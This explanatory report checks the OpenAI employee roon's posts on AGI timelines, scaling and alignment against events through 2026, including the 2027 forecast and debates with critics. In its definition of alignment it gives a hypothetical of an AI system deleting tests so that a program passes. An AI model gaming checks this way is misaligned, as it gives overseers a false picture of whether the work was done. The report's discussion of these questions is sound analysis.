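# roon (@tszzl) on X: statements about AGI and alignment checked against events

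## Who roon is and how the posts can be checked

roon is the pseudonym of a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who posts on X (formerly Twitter) under the handle @tszzl. The account carries jokes, scraps of philosophy and a running commentary on artificial intelligence. Part of that commentary consists of predictions: when AI will match human beings, how much better bigger models will get, whether anybody can stop or steer the process. In June 2026 the account had about 376,000 followers. Some of the predictions are now several years old, which is long enough to compare them with what happened.

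### The account and its link to OpenAI

roon made a name with a joke. In late 2021 roon coined "shape rotator" and "wordcel," labels for people whose gifts are spatial and mathematical and for people whose gifts are verbal, and soon much of the tech industry was using them. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, tells the story in an interview with roon from about late 2024, which a second podcast also ran as The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty*. roon told Shapira that posting began as fun, with no sense of duty behind it. A purpose came later: to "document this era" of AI in San Francisco, in language to match the scale of the industry's ambitions, and perhaps to nudge the world in a good direction. A chronicler who wants language fit for an epic will not always choose the most careful wording, which matters to anyone trying to grade the posts.

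It is unclear when readers first learned where roon worked. The author note under roon's entry in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated survey by the technology publication Return, describes roon as an "anonymous internet commentator" and machine learning researcher and gives no employer. The podcast Infinite Loops (2023) introduced roon that November as "AI researcher, memelord extraordinaire, and techno-optimist." By late February 2024 roon was openly stating the link to OpenAI. A post that month, about how AGI would arrive no matter who died, began by saying that the message should be all the more clarifying "coming from someone at OpenAI." The AI commentator Zvi (2024), in *Read the Roon*, stated the affiliation as fact on March 5. Many readers may have known earlier. But any claim that might predate the job, including the survey answer, is a poor candidate for inside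 information.

Outsiders read the account to hear how people inside a leading AI company talk. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, valued the interview for what it suggested about how people at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at its rivals, think about the near future, though he noted that roon does not speak for the company. It is reasonable to infer colleagues' views from roon's, but the evidence is weak because roon is only one member of staff and an unusually talkative one. Opponents read the account too. Zvi, who disagrees with roon about whether anyone can control the course of AI, called roon one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on the subject because roon engages with the arguments about risk instead of denying them.

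Some readers go further and treat the account as a code, though roon has complained that people always take the vague posts to be about AGI "but they're about love." On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, one user asked *Is any Silly Roon Tweet from 2024 actually cool insider info* about OpenAI, largely to find out whether the nonsense posts were worth deciphering. Traders at one point put the chance of a yes at around 15 percent, and the market closed at the start of 2025 with a no. A yes required proof that satisfied the question's author, so a hidden meaning that nobody could prove would also have ended as a no. Still, nobody produced a convincing example in a year of looking.

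### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds most people across intellectual tasks. The choice of definition can decide whether a forecast succeeds. Return's editors asked their six contributors when a machine would "match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain." A machine with one persistent weakness would fail this standard, though it would only need to match an ordinary person in each domain. roon illustrated the problem with translation. Nearly any large language model can match the median human at translating English into French, because the median human speaks no French. Beating 99 percent of people is a more interesting test, and expectations had since grown to a few models that would do so in all skills. A forecaster who moves from the median to the 99 percent standard has changed the prediction, even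 if both are called AGI. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

Scaling means improving a model by training it with more parameters, data and computing power. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Someone who says that scaling works may mean only that bigger models do better than smaller ones, or may mean that making models bigger will be enough to reach AGI. The second claim is stronger, and evidence for the first is not enough to establish it.

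Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. For example, a system told to stop a program from failing its tests might delete the tests, which follows the instruction but doesn't fix the program. Misalignment matters more in more capable systems because they can do more harm before anyone notices. Good behavior in everyday use isn't enough to show that much stronger systems will behave equally well, so that claim needs separate evidence.

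Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Using a chatbot to write code faster is at most an early stage of this. In full RSI, a system designs, trains and tests its own successor without people. Because there are many stages in between, two people can agree that RSI "has started" and mean quite different events.

### From a post to a verdict

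Checking a post takes three steps before reaching a verdict. The first is to find its earliest wording and date, because paraphrases written after an event tend to fit the event. The second is to establish what the key terms meant when roon wrote them and by when the prediction was supposed to come true. The third is to name an event that would settle whether the post was right, preferably before looking up the outcome, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one that gives a convenient answer.

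In an invented example, a screenshot from late 2023 shows an account announcing that "AI is about to take over the bestseller list." A search turns up a post by the same account from May 4, 2023, saying that "an AI-written novel will make the NYT bestseller list by the end of next year." The May post is the one to grade because it came first and has a deadline, December 31, 2024. A fair definition of "AI-written" is that an AI produced nearly all the sentences and a human editor tidied them. The prediction is correct if such a novel appears on the New York Times fiction list by the deadline.

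| Verdict | When it applies | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The event happened by the deadline, in the sense the author gave it | Such a novel reached the list in November 2024 |
| Partly borne out | A substantial part of it happened, or it happened in a weaker sense | A novel reached the list in time, but a person wrote half of it |
| Wrong | The deadline passed without the event, or something happened that the claim ruled out | No such novel by the end of 2024, even if one arrived in March 2025 |
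| Still open | The deadline lies after December 2026 and nothing has settled the matter | The post gave 2030 as the deadline |
| Not checkable | No event would settle it | The post said only that "novelists are cooked" |

The rule on lateness is harsh because a forecast that misses by three months gets the same verdict as one that misses by thirty years. The report should therefore give the size of the miss beside each verdict.

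Forecasts based on probabilities are also hard to check individually. Return's editors asked each contributor for the year they would name with 50 percent confidence, so roon's answer of 2027 is a median forecast, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Even a forecaster with perfect judgment should see about half of such dates pass without the event, so a single hit or miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's judgment.

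Calling a statement "not checkable" is not a criticism. When roon writes that worrying about AGI dates is idle anxiety, he is giving advice about how to live, which no event could refute. Scenarios are also not checkable. The notes for the Infinite Loops episode list eight numbered "AGI futures," including "The Tragedy of Taiwan" and "Ultra Kessler Syndrome." Sketching eight futures is a way to explore possibilities without predicting any one of them.

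### What survives of the posts

The account has no complete public archive. Older posts survive mainly where somebody quoted them, and people tend to quote startling posts. Zvi wrote *Read the Roon* because the post on AGI's inevitability had caused an uproar, and largely to preserve the argument that followed. A hedged, dull post from the same week was much less likely to be quoted. The posts that are easy to find therefore make roon look bolder than the whole account would, and a percentage score based on them would be a very poor measure of roon's accuracy.

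Quotation can also change a post's wording. A reader of Zvi's article noticed that the word "half" was missing from the most famous line. roon had written that AGI would still happen if roon, Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and half of roon's colleagues dropped dead, but the misquotation included all the colleagues. As the reader pointed out, that version suggests that some other company would build AGI, whereas the original suggests that OpenAI was already close enough for the remaining half to finish the job. Different events would settle these two claims.

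Some posts are missing because roon deleted them. During the same argument, roon said posts are removed "when miscommunication risk is high," not because they contain secrets, which roon claimed never to post, and added that people who take screenshots are being antisocial. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. The deletions could make roon's record look better than it was if they include failed forecasts. They could also make it look worse, since the screenshots that circulate may show the posts roon thought readers would misunderstand. Tolga Bilge, one of the critics in the exchange, remarked that one of roon's replies had already disappeared and responded to it anyway, so later readers have the response without the original. A reliable copy of a deleted post shows that roon once wrote it, but is much weaker evidence that roon stood by it.

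Irony makes it hard to know how seriously to take some of roon's posts, even when the words survive. Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, answered the February 2024 posts with a very long critique of roon's outlook, and roon reposted it with the comment "He kinda cooked my ass." In the later interview with Shapira, roon described this apparent surrender as "partly being theatric" and said both sides had made great points. roon also declined to endorse everything on roon's own side of the thread, and described a philosophy of life that was still changing.

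The best way to tell what roon means by a post is to look for the same view stated more plainly elsewhere. An answer to a direct survey question, or to an interviewer who can ask for clarification, is better evidence than a one-line post. A statement that roon repeats over months is also better evidence than one that appears on a single evening.

### What an employee knows, gains and leaves out

Working at OpenAI presumably lets roon see research and models before the public does. That adds weight to short-term technical claims, such as what the next models will do or whether larger training runs still bring worthwhile gains. It adds little to claims about governments, wages or the fate of humanity, where a machine learning researcher can't see much further than a well-read outsider. Even on technical matters, readers see roon's confidence but not the evidence behind it. The Manifold question's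 creator asserted, without giving an example, that roon had "definitely" passed on inside information in posts that made ordinary sense; roon says the account carries no secrets. If roon is right, a confident post may rest on an unreleased result or on the mood in the office that week, and readers can't tell which.

A financial interest would bias roon's posts in a more consistent direction. OpenAI was changing its leadership ahead of an expected stock market listing in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and hoped to overtake its rival Anthropic in sales to businesses. If roon holds shares, as staff at technology companies often do, they are worth more when investors believe that AGI is near and that OpenAI will build it safely. That is a reason to discount such claims until events settle them, after which the forecaster's motives no longer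 affect the verdict.

Statements that go against roon's interests are better evidence of what roon believes. The line in roon's 2026 profile about pacing the frontier (deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models) is therefore stronger evidence than the earlier profile motto that Zvi recalled, that the "spice must flow." It still calls for some caution, because a slowdown can benefit a company if it also binds the company's rivals.

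Money is not roon's only stake. In March 2024 he defended the idea of work as a duty and wrote that "persistent action requires faith." Someone who believes this has a reason to sound surer than the evidence justifies. Labenz had a related worry about the interview. Part of roon's optimism rested on the good guys building powerful AI first, and Labenz distrusts any analysis that starts by deciding who the good guys are, because people often fail to question that assumption when it matters most.

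As an employee, roon cannot discuss everything, so the posts leave things out. When Shapira brought up the reputation of OpenAI's leaders on safety, he told roon there was no need to comment. Silence on such a subject could reflect agreement, indifference or prudence, and it would be a mistake to infer any of them. Reassurance is hard to weigh for the same reason. In 2024 roon wrote of having taken worries about the deployment of AI to the company's leadership, and added, "In each case I was wrong to worry." Zvi presumed this meant that the situation had worked out and that somebody had handled it. That may be right, but an outsider does not know what the worries were, what the leaders did about them, or what roon would have felt free to post if one of the worries had proved right. Outsiders therefore cannot check the statement, even if roon was being entirely candid.

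## The 2027 forecast for AGI and the early claims about scaling

roon's clearest forecast is the opening line of the answer to Return's survey. roon wrote that AGI would come in 2027 "for the digital world" and in 2037 "for the real world," and then gave reasons at some length. Most of the reasons contain predictions of their own, and some of these are easier to check than the headline date.

### When roon wrote it and what the date meant

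The online copy of roon's answer has no date. It is on the website of Blaze Media, which bought Return from its first owner, New Founding, and the 2026 copyright line at the bottom applies to the website, not the article. A separate copy of Max Anton Brewer's reply to the same survey, Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), has a note saying that Brewer wrote it for the magazine's fall 2022 edition. roon's forecast is consistent with that date, since it puts the real-world milestone in 2037, "perhaps 15 years" away. The economist Robin Hanson's answer is also consistent with it. Hanson names GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demonstrations in the news, and anyone writing after ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022 would probably have mentioned it.

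Return's editors asked only about intellectual domains, so 2027 is roon's answer to their question. roon added 2037 for a machine that can also act in the physical world. roon never says whether the machines of 2027 will match most people or meet the stricter 99 percent standard. Matching most people is the fairer test of the 2027 date, because the editors asked about that.

By a looser definition, AGI arrived about four years before roon's 2027 forecast. In notes on AI timelines, Matuschak called GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI," because on short intellectual tasks it did as well as a typical well-educated teenager and often much better.

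The other contributors disagreed widely. Brewer, an independent AI researcher, expected AGI sooner than roon did. Anton Troynikov, whose company Chroma works on AI, expected it a few years after roon's date, and Niklas Blanchard and Hanson expected it much later.

| Contributor | Date for AGI | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer | 2025 | Public forecasts kept moving earlier, so extend the trend |
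| roon | 2027 (digital), 2037 (physical) | Models keep improving as they and their datasets grow |
| Troynikov | 2032 | Human intellect is not especially complex |
| Blanchard | Around 2050 | Machines must still learn how to learn from general data |
| Hanson | Around 2150 | Startling demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950 |

roon's date looks bold beside Hanson's, but it was close to the consensus on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts. According to Return, the community there expected a digital-only general AI in 2028. TEDxBoston's *AI Speakers for March 6* (2023), the program for a day of talks, put the community's date for "Weak AGI" at 2027, down from 2042. The word "weak" matters, because roon was naming about the same year for something harder.

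Because 2027 is a median forecast, one outcome can't prove or refute it, but it can still be evidence for roon's view or for that of someone who disagreed. Hanson was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years. Suppose that meant a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027. If AGI arrives by then, roon will have given that outcome ten times the probability Hanson did, which would be strong evidence for roon's view over Hanson's. If it doesn't, Hanson will have given that outcome 95 percent and roon 50, a ratio of less than two to one, so the miss would count only slightly against roon at first. It would count more with every further year without AGI, but nobody can say how quickly, because roon gave only the median, not the spread.

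### The argument from scaling

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. As developers make models larger and train them on more data, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers call the formulas that describe this curve scaling laws.

roon's next step is that equal drops in the loss are not equally valuable. A big drop early in training might mean only that the model has picked up the idea of sentiment. A tiny drop near the end might mean that it has "solved" quantitative reasoning. The reason is that the loss is an average over all the text, and few passages involve mathematics. If mathematical passages make up 1 percent of the tokens, and the model's loss on them falls by 0.5, the overall loss falls by just 0.005. Someone watching the curve would see almost nothing while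 the model learned to do sums. roon calls these unpredictable gains in ability phase transitions.

Some of the suddenness may come from how people score the tests. If problems need ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will solve about 3 percent of them, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will solve about 60 percent. The underlying skill could have grown steadily while the score jumped. This weakens the claim that something abrupt happens inside the model, though it matters less to a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

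From this, roon predicts that a giant model will "likely" pass through a phase transition within five to ten years and become "virtually unbeatable at most feats of symbolic reasoning about the world." Counting from fall 2022, that is 2027 to 2032. The prediction doesn't quite match the headline, because 2027 is the very start of that window. Perhaps roon thought that digital AGI, which only has to match most people, could come before near-unbeatable reasoning. Neither date follows from the argument. If the transitions are unpredictable, a smooth curve can suggest that more of them are coming but not when.

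roon expects physical skill to come later because people can learn so little of it from text. Reading about tennis, for example, won't give anyone a 150 mph serve. roon doubts that such coordination is as hard as the most complex abstract reasoning, citing the peregrine falcon, which catches moving prey in a dive with quite a small brain. The falcon benefits from a billion years of evolution, which roon treats as a gigantic training run. On this view, the obstacle for robots is a shortage of data. Troynikov predicts the same order because of Moravec's paradox, the idea that perception and movement feel easy to people only because these abilities evolved over such a long time, which makes them harder to copy than chess or theorem proving.

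roon also made an exception to the forecast, writing that "all bets are off" if developers both use up the worthwhile text online and cannot produce more. Developers did find ways to produce more, mainly by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check. This is part of how they train the reasoning models discussed in the next section. The exception therefore has not applied so far, and it would be a poor excuse if 2027 passed without AGI.

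### An essay from September 2022

roon had made much the same case for scaling a little earlier, in *Text Is the Universal Interface* (2022), dated September 8. The essay compares language models to the small programs of the Unix operating system, which people can chain together because each one takes in text and puts out text. A user who finds the right prompt has in effect made a new program. Models get smarter "like clockwork," roon wrote, as researchers enlarge them and their datasets, and anyone who gives up on them after seeing some discouraging errors should remember that Copernicus's system at first predicted the planets' orbits less well than its rival. The comparison shows that early errors don't refute a new approach. It can't show that this approach was the right one, since plenty of failed theories made early errors too.

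Willison (2022) quoted one passage on September 12, so a second dated copy of it survives. The quotation includes roon's remark that many researchers had begun to see that "data scale trumps most other priorities." Roon was describing what researchers thought at the time, so the remark can't be graded as a forecast.

*Text Is the Universal Interface* contains one forecast that was tested quickly. It says that prompting may "soon" stop looking like engineering and become "a simple dialogue with the machine." In 2022, getting good work from a model took careful wording and several worked examples, and longer prompts cost more. ChatGPT appeared twelve weeks after the essay and made dialogue the usual way to use a language model. The forecast was right, although people still write long, careful instructions for AI agents doing complicated jobs. How impressive it was depends on whether roon already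 worked at OpenAI, which outsiders don't know.

In a reply on a personal blog, Recto objected to the essay's Unix comparison because Unix tools read and write text but do not understand English. A language model takes requests in natural language, which almost nothing else in computing does. The objection is sound but barely weakens the forecast. If anything, natural language made ChatGPT easy to use.

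### Symbolic reasoning and the mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best test of the claim about symbolic reasoning because proofs are either right or wrong. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. By September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that had been beyond every AI.

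A benchmark has known answers, so a high score shows only that a model can reach results people already have. That autumn, AI also found new results. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every assignment takes 2^*n* attempts. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows exponentially with *n* for any method, and computer scientists had built many other results on it. On October 26 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times described in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The release included a version of the proof that a computer had checked line by line. Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), reported that one of its internal models had found the core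 of an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis ten days earlier, with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove that conjecture about the prime numbers since 1859.

Work on elliptic curves is a better counterexample to the claim that AI is virtually unbeatable than P versus NP, which neither people nor AI had solved by early December. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches broke a long-standing record by extending a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, rather than replacing it.

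roon's claim has largely come true for mathematics, slightly before the window he predicted. It is still open until 2032 for "most feats of symbolic reasoning about the world", because law, strategy and medical diagnosis involve facts that no proof checker can verify. It is also doubtful that the progress came about as he expected, through a leap deep in the training of one giant model. It came through a series of models over fourteen months, many of them trained to reason at length, and we can't tell from the scores whether any single training run contained a leap.

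The claim would have been easier to grade if roon had specified a test, as Jacob Steinhardt did around the same time. In a 2023 forecast recorded in *2023 in AI predictions*, Steinhardt gave even odds that a 2030 model would be better and faster than the median member of a university mathematics department at proving five random theorems from a named journal. Anyone could run that contest. The results of 2026 make a win for the model look very likely, years before Steinhardt's date.

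### Programmers before welders

roon expected AI to replace highly paid creative work sooner than routine manual work, and the argument was about cost. Software development is expensive, mostly textual, and only occasionally touches the physical world, so it is "absolutely worth it to light GPUs on fire" to make programmers more efficient. (GPUs are the chips that run AI models.) Building an AI to do undersea welding might not pay for a long time.

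*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share later reversed didn't rise. But the order gave developers a strong incentive to propose more changes, if necessary by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. roon was right that AI would make programmers more efficient, but much of the gain doesn't seem to reach users.

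Neither study shows that AI replaced programmers, which was roon's word. The closest evidence is that undergraduate enrollment in American computer and information science programs fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Enrollment reflects what students expect of the job market, and a count of jobs would be better evidence. The claim is only partly borne out because AI reached software early and changed it a great deal, but there is little evidence that it replaced programmers.

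roon also guessed that there would be no "massive job losses" in "those first few years," and that countries with advanced industries would prosper. Return's editors had asked about the five years after AGI arrives, so the clock for this guess hasn't started. It would be a mistake to count the absence of mass unemployment in 2026 as a success for roon, or to count job losses before AGI as a failure.

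### The company with the best model

roon guessed that whichever company had the best models would hold "massive and compounding" technological leads. One reason was that models with trillions of parameters are very hard to engineer. The other was that the smartest models would probably suggest ways to improve themselves, so the leader would get the best help and pull further ahead. The company's people would then become the wealthiest humans ever to exist.

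By late 2026, models were losing the top ranking within weeks. On October 28, the testing company Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that a Google model had taken first place on its index. In November, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked Google's next model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three companies had clearly learned to do the difficult engineering, and the best Chinese models were only months behind them.

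These rankings are evidence against the guess, but they do not disprove it. They cover only models that outsiders can test, and the companies keep stronger ones to themselves. The guess is also about the world after AGI as roon pictures it, when a model's help should be far more useful to its makers than it is now. It would be wrong as a description of the four years since 2022, but as a forecast of what follows AGI it is still open, like the prediction about wealth. The answer depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which companies began to measure in 2026.

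### The physical world

roon's idea for 2037 was more a hope than a plan. A very strong language model would write a learning algorithm and improve it repeatedly, so that a machine could learn in the real world from far less data than the internet provides. *Text Is the Universal Interface* describes an early link between language models and robots. Researchers gave a model a list of moves the robot could make and used it to identify the sensible ones, such as finding the sponge before washing the dishes. roon thought text could not supply the physical knowledge a robot also needs, such as how to grip a wet plate.

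The order roon predicted has held so far. AI has proved famous theorems, and no robot can yet do the range of physical work that an ordinary adult can. That is weak evidence about 2037, which is eleven years away. A robot would be strong evidence for roon if it could learn an unfamiliar manual trade about as fast as an apprentice, but not if it only performed one rehearsed task well.

### The scenarios of 2023

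roon's essay "AGI Futures" and the Infinite Loops interview of November 2023 add color to these forecasts but no dates. Besides the scenarios already mentioned, the episode's notes list titles such as "Balrog Awakened," "Dumb Matter" and "CEV Super Intelligence." CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. When Infinite Loops repeated the episode in September 2025, the host presented it as an old favorite, and the notes still had no deadline that anyone could check.

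*2023 in AI predictions* collects dated claims by dozens of people, but none by roon. The claims range from Elon Musk's "less than 3 years" for an AI that could write a novel as good as J.K. Rowling's or discover new physics, to a paper that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. The compiler asked readers for additions, and a commenter complained that the list favored short timelines, so the absence doesn't show that roon made no forecasts that year, but it leaves the Return answer as the one to grade.

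### Where the 2027 date stands

In early December 2026 the forecast had almost thirteen months left. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more confident than roon had been. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his provisional estimate for the same deadline, the end of 2027. The word "minimal" suggests that his standard for AGI was close to Return's.

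The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a much stricter standard. It gives estimates of 35 to 65 percent for the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard is at least as demanding as roon's 99 percent standard, and the middle of the range matches the even odds he gave four years earlier. The update also says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially.

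The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That event is narrower than AGI, so someone could agree with Erdil and still expect digital AGI on roon's schedule. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. If full automation includes manual work, the comparable date is roon's 2037, only three years earlier.

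## 2024 and 2025: AGI as inevitable, and the argument over alignment

In late February 2024 roon, who had given a date for AGI in 2022, told readers that worrying about timelines was idle anxiety and that they would do better to ask whether their parents hated them or their wives loved them. "Things are accelerating," roon wrote, and "pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve agi imo." In a follow-up, roon wrote that AGI would still happen if roon, Altman and half of roon's colleagues dropped dead, and concluded, "If I don't feel any control everyone else certainly shouldn't."

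The text accompanying an audio edition of Zvi's article still misquotes the line without "half," which turns a statement about OpenAI's own progress into one about its rivals. But even the original doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI was close to AGI. roon may only have meant that the work no longer depended on anyone in particular, and the sentence about control supports that reading. The fairest claim to test is that nobody at OpenAI was indispensable, because both versions imply it.

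### The objections and roon's replies

Leahy thanked roon for the honesty and concluded that people now had to do something about it. Simeon, another critic, rejected the premise, arguing that fewer than 200 people at the frontier were irreplaceable, that OpenAI was more than a year ahead, and that any one of those people could affect the timeline. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, pointed out that AGI takes large numbers of engineers on million-dollar salaries and a steady supply of very complex hardware. Bilge partly agreed with roon, saying that a less responsible company would take OpenAI's place if it stopped, which was why governments had to step in.

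roon answered that the post had been about saving anxiety for things within one's control. Leahy was "obviously not powerless" and should do what he could for his cause. Most people, though, have no insight into whether AGI will end in ruin, and even an alignment researcher does better work out of curiosity than out of dread. roon also denied being "e/acc," or effective accelerationist, the name of a movement for unrestrained technological acceleration, and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win."

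These replies concede a lot. If Leahy has power, not everyone should feel as little control as roon does. Zvi thought the advice against useless worry was good and the claim that nobody could affect the outcome was bad. roon's own behavior supports Zvi, since someone who takes worries about deployment to the company's leaders, as roon had done, must think the leaders can do something about them.

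Leahy then wrote the long critique that roon said had "cooked" him. Leahy wanted the world to be good, not just to feel good about it, and he complained that an ethic of duty can justify anything, depending on which duty you pick. Christian Keil, a reader, pointed out that Leahy never explained why roon was wrong. Leahy agreed. He had criticized roon's way of thinking but not his claims about AI. On March 7 roon replied that people have to commit to things. He said nobody should reconsider a marriage every time someone attractive walks past, and that an indecisive Oppenheimer would have "ceded the bomb to the Germans." Zvi answered that the Germans never got very close to a bomb. He also thought people should reconsider a commitment like building AGI when they learn something important.

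Much of the quarrel was about how to live, which no event can settle. The two factual parts were whether the field's existing direction would lead to AGI and whether losing particular people, or a particular company, would slow progress much.

### Reasoning models and "nothing needs to change course"

In September 2024, less than seven months after roon's post, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. To make a reasoning model, developers then add a long stage of reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the model writes, for example, sixteen attempts. If three reach the right answer, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the other thirteen less likely. After many problems, the model writes long chains of reasoning,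 checks them and backtracks after mistakes, although nobody wrote those chains for it to copy.

Developers could now also improve results by using more computing power on each answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, o1's score rose from roughly 20 percent to 80 percent with about 100 times as much computing per question. roon has admitted to being unable to score 80 percent. More reinforcement learning also helped, but only half as much for each tenfold increase in computing, so the same gain needed about 10,000 times (100 squared) as much training.

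There is a good case that this was a change of course. In 2022 roon had expected the leap to come from one giant model trained on text. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was close to a test of that idea, and it reportedly fell short of OpenAI's own expectations. *A Bear Case*, an essay written soon afterward, took GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 as signs of steep diminishing returns and predicted that no known method would be enough for AGI.

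In roon's favor, o1 was a pretrained language model with more training on top. The same company made it with the same sort of chips, and OpenAI had been using reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT helpful since 2022. Work on o1 was almost certainly under way when roon posted, so an employee could well have counted it as part of the course. This seems the fairer reading of the 2024 post, but it also makes the post less impressive, because "course" could then cover whatever OpenAI did next.

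GPT-5 followed o3 in August 2025, and at first it seemed to count against roon's view of AGI. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, it performed about as well as o3 and was not much better than competing models. However, *AI #129* (2025) distinguishes between the several models released as GPT-5. The reasoning version clearly improved on o3, while the basic version less clearly improved on GPT-4o. Besides, o3 was only a few months old, so a small gain over it did not show that progress had stalled. A little later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, Labenz described GPT-5 as generally understood to be on trend. Several companies' models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. Even so, Labenz noted that many of the sharpest observers had moved their dates for AGI later.

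roon's claim is still open, since AGI by Return's standard has not clearly arrived. The mathematics of 2026 is evidence for it all the same, and makes the prediction of steep diminishing returns look poor.

### The people who left OpenAI

OpenAI lost many of its leaders, though never half its staff at once. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who had led work with him on aligning superintelligence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced their departures in September, the month of the o1 preview. By the end of the year, Labenz was describing "huge turnover" at the top of research, safety and policy on The Cognitive Revolution. OpenAI later released o3 and GPT-5, which is fairly strong evidence against the idea that any one of these people could have held up AGI by leaving.

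Simeon's other premise was that OpenAI led by more than a year, and that lead did not last either. By August 2025 the company's long-awaited model was roughly level with its rivals' models, and in late 2026 the top position was changing hands within weeks. If OpenAI had closed in 2025, other companies could have carried on with little delay.

But people who resign usually keep working, and several of OpenAI's former leaders joined or founded other AI companies, so the field kept their skills. Their departures are little evidence of what would happen if hundreds of researchers stopped altogether, and no evidence of what would happen if governments cut off the supply of chips. PauseAI's point that a project can need thousands of engineers even when it could replace any one of them also still holds. roon was right that no single person was indispensable, but it doesn't follow that people acting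 together have no control. OpenAI's next chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came to a similar view. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases him as saying that people can steer progress in AI and have so far mostly steered it toward self-improvement.

Departures from safety teams may affect how carefully a company builds AGI, even if they don't affect when it does so. They continued into 2026. LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led safety systems at OpenAI, resigned that fall, citing the risks of rapid acceleration.

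### The conversation with Liron Shapira

roon set out a fuller case on alignment in the Doom Debates interview, recorded around December 2024. AGI was "very near," roon told Shapira, so near that people now had to quibble about definitions. Something very close to general robotics was probably two to three years away. This is a large change from the 2037 of the Return survey, even if "very close to general robotics" is an easier target than AGI for the physical world. The window runs from about now to the end of 2027, and the two-year mark has arrived without such a robot.

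Shapira asked for roon's "p(doom)," the probability of catastrophe, and defined doom as the loss of most of the value in human life. roon resisted giving a number, then settled on likely less than 1 percent but more than zero. The figure excluded outcomes that roon considered bad but short of doom, such as a military dictatorship run on AI, or one group of AIs locking in its values for a very long time. roon also said "obviously" to signing the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. roon said it would be "logically incoherent" to expect AI to change everything and pose no such risk.

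The optimism came mainly from how existing models behave. A model that learns from human writing picks up human ideas about what is good and safe, and later training draws a helpful character out of them. roon, with some detachment, called the result "alignment by default." The example was Grok, which came out sounding rather woke even though xAI had set out to build an alternative to "woke" chatbots. This suggests that pretraining strongly shapes a model's character, but it is odd evidence for alignment, since xAI failed to get the character it wanted. Labenz had another objection. He had used an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI added its safety training and found it "often shockingly amoral," so at least some of the good behavior did not come by default.

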